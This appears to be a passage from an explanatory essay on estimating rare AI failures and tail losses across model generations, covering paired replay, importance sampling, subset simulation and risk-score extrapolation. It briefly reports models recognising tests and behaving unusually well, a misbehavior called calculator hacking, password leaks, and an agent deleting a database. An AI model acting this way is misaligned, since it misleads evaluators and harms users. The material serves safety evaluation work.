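The researchers registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts after the release but before looking at the outcomes. They later corrected mistakes in the figures for both comparison methods. The simulation had no significant advantage over assuming unchanged rates at any stage. Its advantage over the existing test in predicting rates shrank after the corrections, and the researchers no longer count that result as confirmatory.

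Williams and colleagues preregistered a detection limit of about 0.003%, or one in 35,000, for new kinds of misbehavior in real GPT-5.4 traffic. They assumed that their audit would find any new kind that occurred at least ten times in a sample of about 700,000. A misbehavior with a rate of one in 35,000 would occur 20 times on average in that sample, and the chance of fewer than ten occurrences is 0.5%. They allowed for up to ten new kinds, so the chance of missing any of them is at most 5%.

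The other figure, one in 200,000 messages, comes from OpenAI's post, not the paper, and is described there as the rate below which the method can't be expected to measure a behavior. It matches the roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations available for simulating GPT-5.4. A behavior at that rate would occur once on average in 200,000 replays and would be absent from 37% of such simulations, so the figure is a limit on seeing a behavior at all. The preregistered limit requires 20 expected occurrences, which would raise the minimum rate for 200,000 replays to one in 10,000.

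Models A and B cause incidents at that rate. Replaying 200,000 tasks with each would produce about 20 incidents per model, which would give the test of α only 17% power. The replays would include about one loss above $10,000 from A and have a 0.5% chance of including a loss above $1 million. Williams and colleagues similarly note that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million.

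### From chat replies to agents

The forecasts above cover single chat responses, and the study excluded Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), business accounts and conversations with file attachments. An agent's loss usually develops over many steps, each of which depends on what its tools return. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict, so another language model has to simulate the tools.

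Williams and colleagues tried this with about 120,000 Codex sessions from OpenAI's own staff. They gave the tool simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A separate model tried to pick out the real session from a pair. It mistook the simulated session for the real one in 11.6% of pairs when the simulator lacked these aids and in 49.5% when it had them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

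That is encouraging, but a simulator can look realistic on ordinary sessions and still be inaccurate on the rare ones that matter for the tail. In a replay of the PocketOS session, a simulated tool might have applied the 48-hour delay that the provider's API lacked. The session would have looked plausible, but the loss would have been close to zero.

A replay also starts partway through the older model's work. If the older model made a poor plan at step 5 and the replay begins at step 40, the newer model starts with that plan already in place. It may recover or fail because of the plan, but neither outcome shows what it would have done from the start. For dollar losses, it is therefore safest to measure whole tasks, even though running one costs much more than generating a single response.

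Replaying the same contexts with both models does have an advantage over comparing models before and after a release, because it removes the effect of changing traffic. In OpenAI's data, the median week-to-week variation in misbehavior rates under a single model was larger than the median change from one model to the next, although changes to system prompts and other settings may explain part of the weekly variation. Replay also reduces the chance that a model recognizes a test and behaves unusually well. When GPT-5.2 had to judge whether sessions came from a test, it classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of conventional evaluations.

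Outside auditors rarely have access to a company's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, and the simulation identified the better of two models 64% of the time.

### Importance sampling

When failures are concentrated in a recognizable part of the work, an analyst can test that part more heavily and correct for it afterward, a method called importance sampling. If a task has probability p of appearing in real work and probability q of appearing in the test, the analyst weights each result from it by p/q.

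Suppose 1% of a firm's tasks let the agent delete data. The agent causes an incident in one in 100 of those tasks and one in a million of the rest, or about one in 10,000 overall. A random sample of 10,000 tasks would contain about 100 deletion tasks and produce one incident on average.

Suppose the test instead uses 5,000 deletion tasks and 5,000 others. Deletion tasks are then 50 times as common in the test as in real work, so each incident from one counts as 1/50. The test produces about 50 such incidents, which together count as one. Dividing that one by the 10,000 tasks gives the right rate, one in 10,000, with a standard error of about 20%. A random sample would need about 250,000 tasks to be that precise.

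The weights can also inflate an estimate, because each incident among the other 5,000 tasks counts as 1.98. Only about one test in 200 would include such an incident, but that test's estimate would be roughly three times the true rate. The saving from importance sampling also depends on a good guess about where the failures are. If the other tasks actually failed once in 20,000 runs instead of once in a million, the saving would shrink from a factor of 25 to about 1.5.

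Losses can carry the same weights. The estimate of the tail is then

P(loss above x per task) ≈ (1/N) × Σ wᵢ × [1 if lossᵢ is above x, otherwise 0].

In the example, collecting 250 incidents from deletion tasks would take 25,000 tasks per model, a hundredth of the 2.5 million needed with random sampling. But those incidents would only give an estimate of α for deletion tasks. If routine work had fewer incidents and a heavier tail, the test would provide almost no information about the largest losses from routine work.

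Testers do not have to know in advance which inputs are dangerous. The method in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) starts from ordinary inputs, finds which ones produce errors, draws more like them, and repeats. It also includes some draws from the original distribution, which keeps the importance weights bounded. If half the draws come from it, for instance, no weight can exceed 2.

Importance sampling is harder for long tasks because the weights multiply. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) uses it for a robot that fails in about one of every 2,800 trials. Without it, observing 100 failures would take about 280,000 trials. When the sampling changes the robot's situation at every step, a trial's weight is the product of the weights for its steps. If the weights at each of 100 independent steps have a mean of 1 and a variance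 of 0.05, the mean square of their product is 1.05^100, or about 130. Then 13,000 trials provide roughly as much information as 100 equally weighted ones.

### Making a model misbehave on purpose

Importance sampling can also target a model's outputs instead of its inputs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular question. They build an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activations in a direction associated with harmful answers, then sample answers from it. They weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. For example, a harmful answer with a probability of one in a million under the original model and one in a thousand under the unsafe version counts as a thousandth of a failure.

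They started with 313 harmful questions, without any tricks to get around the model's safeguards. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it always chose its most likely next word. With 10,000 random answers per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. Many questions therefore had a small chance of a bad answer, and pairing helps least in that situation. Sampling repeatedly also changed which models looked safest.

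The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas 500 ordinary answers would contain an average of 0.05 harmful ones at that rate. The check is weak for the rarest harmful answers because the reference estimates came from 10,000 ordinary answers, which contain only one harmful answer on average at that rate, and because the comparison left out questions whose reference estimate was zero.

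Small changes in wording had large effects. For one question to the model Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was 5 in a trillion, but a paraphrase raised it to about 1.5 in a thousand. An estimate for a single prompt is therefore weak evidence of the risk in deployment, and comparing two models requires many prompts, in the proportions users would send them. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, from September 2026, has the same limitation.

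 That paper also holds the prompt fixed and estimates how often the model's possible continuations fail.

The method of Angell and colleagues requires access to the model's weights and relies on another model to judge harm. They tested it only on single answers from models that do not reason at length before answering. They give a formula for longer interactions, but it multiplies the importance weights from every turn. In comparisons between generations, the method can also make a newer model look safer than it is, because the estimate will usually be too low if the unsafe version rarely produces the newer model's typical failures.

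### Subset simulation and RareTrap

Subset simulation approaches a rare outcome in stages. Choose rising severity levels L₁, L₂ and so on up to L_m. A response that passes the last level must have passed all the others, so

P(above L_m) = P(above L₁) × P(above L₂ | above L₁) × … × P(above L_m | above L_(m−1)).

If each factor is one in ten, four stages reach a probability of one in 10,000, and no stage requires estimating a probability below 10%. The hard part is generating new cases that are already above a given level. The usual solution is to start from cases that passed that level, change them slightly at random, and keep only the changed cases that are still above it.

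*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies this to language models with a tool called RareTrap. RareTrap turns a list of 200 random numbers into a short prompt, using the vocabulary of a small "surrogate" model. Small changes to the numbers produce variants of the prompt. Each run starts with up to 1,000 prompts, keeps the 100 with the most severe responses, and generates 900 more from those at each further stage. The method needs only the model's responses, so it works on commercial models.

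Severity means either the length of a response in tokens (words or pieces of words) or how repetitive it is. In one run on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a tenth of responses were longer than 878 tokens, and the later stages reached 20,000 tokens after a total of 3,700 responses. The last column shows the value of α that would connect each row to the one above it.

| Response longer than | Estimated probability | Implied α |
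|---|---|---|
| 878 tokens | 10% | – |
| 1,719 tokens | 1% | 3.4 |
| 8,118 tokens | 0.1% | 1.5 |
| 20,000 tokens | 0.034% | 1.2 |

These values are rough because they come from a single run, but they fall steeply, which means the tail gets heavier further out. A power law fitted to the first two rows would underestimate the probability of a response above 20,000 tokens by a factor of about 150. Sampling the severe region directly can reveal a change like this, which extrapolating from mild cases would miss.

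Among ten open models tested with the same surrogate, the estimated probability that a response would reach at least 20,000 tokens ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. GPT-5.4 reached that length on 1.3% of prompts, about 39 times as often as Sonnet 4.6. But the two commercial models ran at different reasoning settings, and a safety filter blocked 73% of the prompts meant for Sonnet.

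Eshra and colleagues warn that these probabilities are not estimates of how often a behavior occurs in deployment. The prompts are strings of tokens that few users would type, and a different surrogate can change an estimate by up to two orders of magnitude. Two models can be compared by using the same surrogate for both, but the size of the measured difference still depends on which surrogate is used. With one surrogate, Qwen3.8-27B was 55 times as likely as Nemotron 3.5 Lightning to produce an overlong response, and with another it was 13 times as likely.

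RareTrap agreed with ordinary sampling in the four configurations where the researchers compared them. The researchers claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities those comparisons covered.

To apply the method to agents, severity would have to be measured as the dollar loss from a complete task. An overlong response costs little, since 20,000 tokens at $15 per million come to 30 cents. The method's stages also require outcomes of intermediate severity. If an agent either deletes a database or does no damage, there are no intermediate losses to guide sampling toward the deletion, and the method loses most of its advantage.

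### Extrapolating from risk scores

A test without failures can still contain useful information if some tasks came closer to failure than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure this with a query's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that a response to that query shows the unwanted behavior. They convert it into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

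and assume that for high scores the logarithm of the share of queries above ψ falls along a straight line:

ln P(score above ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative.

They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries expected in deployment.

Suppose one query in 100 scores above −2.0 (an elicitation probability of 0.06%) and one in 1,000 scores above −1.5 (1.1%). The threshold rises by 0.5 with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, so one query in 100,000 should score above −0.5, an elicitation probability of at least 19%. A test of 1,000 queries could therefore forecast a query that fails regularly, even if the test contained no such query.

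The researchers tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when 900 queries were used to forecast the highest among 90,000. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

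The method was usually close, but its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of the experiments also scored the probability of a particular sentence or keyword, which takes much less computation than the probability of a useful harmful answer. Angell and colleagues propose replacing such stand-ins with their importance-sampling estimates.

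### Why the straight line can fail

Extending the line requires the tail to stay straight well beyond the test, and the test to include the kinds of query that will score highest in deployment. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, examined what happens when these assumptions fail. They split the forecast error into parts:

forecast − actual highest score = rank term + curvature term − occupancy term + remainder.

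The rank term is random error caused by which queries happen to be in the test and in deployment. It has the same distribution for every model when measured relative to the local slope of the tail. With ten scores, it makes the forecast too high on average. The curvature term arises when the tail is not straight, making the forecast too low if scores rise faster than the line and too high if they level off. The occupancy term arises when deployment contains a rare kind of query that the test missed, and it always makes the forecast too low.

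One of their experiments shows how easily a test can miss a kind of query. Specially optimized attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. The test had 44 prompts and the simulated deployment had 891, so the test had an 87% chance of containing no such attack, while the deployment had a 94% chance of containing at least one. Fitting the line differently cannot correct for an attack that resembles none of the test prompts.

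Schwarzer and Niekum then tried the forecast on real WildChat prompts marked as toxic. The score was based on the probability that a response began with an offensive word. They tested eleven open models, six from the Qwen3 family and five from Gemma 3, and repeated each forecast 200 times with different prompts. For every model, forecasts from 44 test prompts were typically too low at some deployment size. At each model's worst size, the true highest probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast, depending on the model. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to predict.

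The forecast can also be too high, as it was on average for four of five other WildChat scores, including response length, at the main sample size. For a similar offensive-word score on the smallest Qwen3 model, the forecast was too low on average with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 25,000. An analyst therefore can't apply a standard correction, and the error may differ in sign or size between two models.

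They propose training the model until its scores follow the line. In a test where the model had to guard a password, this reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold and made leaks much rarer. But if a developer trained only the newer model this way, its forecast could be accurate while its predecessor's was still far too low, and the newer model could look riskier even if it was safer. Schwarzer and Niekum also note that training against a score can make it a worse measure of the underlying risk.

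If the score is the logarithm of a dollar loss, the straight line means that losses follow a power law, and its slope is −α. An estimate of α from only the ten highest scores would be at least as imprecise as one from ten losses. The main advantage of risk scores is that every task has one, including tasks that cause no loss. But a task with a high probability of failure won't necessarily cause a large loss. If an agent often issues wrong $50 refunds and almost never deletes a database, ranking tasks by the probability of failure would put the refunds first.

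### Comparing two generations

Every method here can compare two models, provided certain things are the same for both.

| Method | What it estimates | What a fair comparison needs | What a loss distribution still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired replay | How often a behavior occurs per response | The same contexts, tools and graders | Whole tasks, and a dollar value for each failure |
| Importance sampling | The same rate, or the rate for one prompt | The same target mix of inputs, and sampling that reaches both models' failures | A dollar value for each weighted failure |
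| Subset simulation | The probability of passing each severity level | The same prompt distribution and severity measure | Realistic tasks, with severity in dollars |
| Risk-score extrapolation | The highest failure probability among many inputs | The same inputs, and similar forecast errors | The size of the loss on each input, not just the worst one |

Paired replay of whole tasks is the most direct of these methods, and importance sampling can make it practical by choosing which tasks to replay. Both models should be run in the simulator, because comparing the newer model's simulated failures with the older one's real record would count every fault in the simulator as a difference between the models, as happened in the forecast for calculator hacking.

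The comparison can still be biased when both models use the same simulator. The recorded tool responses come from the older model's sessions, so the simulator can return real responses when that model repeats its earlier actions. A newer model that takes a different path gets more invented responses. If the simulator is less likely to reproduce the newer model's larger losses, that model's tail will look lighter than it is, as with selective reporting. Running commands in a copy of the system avoids part of this problem, because the damage then results from the command instead of another model's guess.

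Old logs also leave out work that people will only start giving to the newer model. Suppose a replay correctly estimates that model B has an α of 1.5 and an expected loss of $0.30 per task on A's old tasks. After the release, 2% of B's tasks are of a new kind, such as approving payments. These new tasks have one incident per 1,000 and an α of 1.2. B's expected loss rises to about $0.41 per task, and million-dollar losses become 2.6 times as common as the replay implied. Replaying ten times as many old tasks would narrow the margin of error without correcting the estimate. The analyst would have to write test tasks for the new kind of work in advance, or add real ones as soon as they appear.
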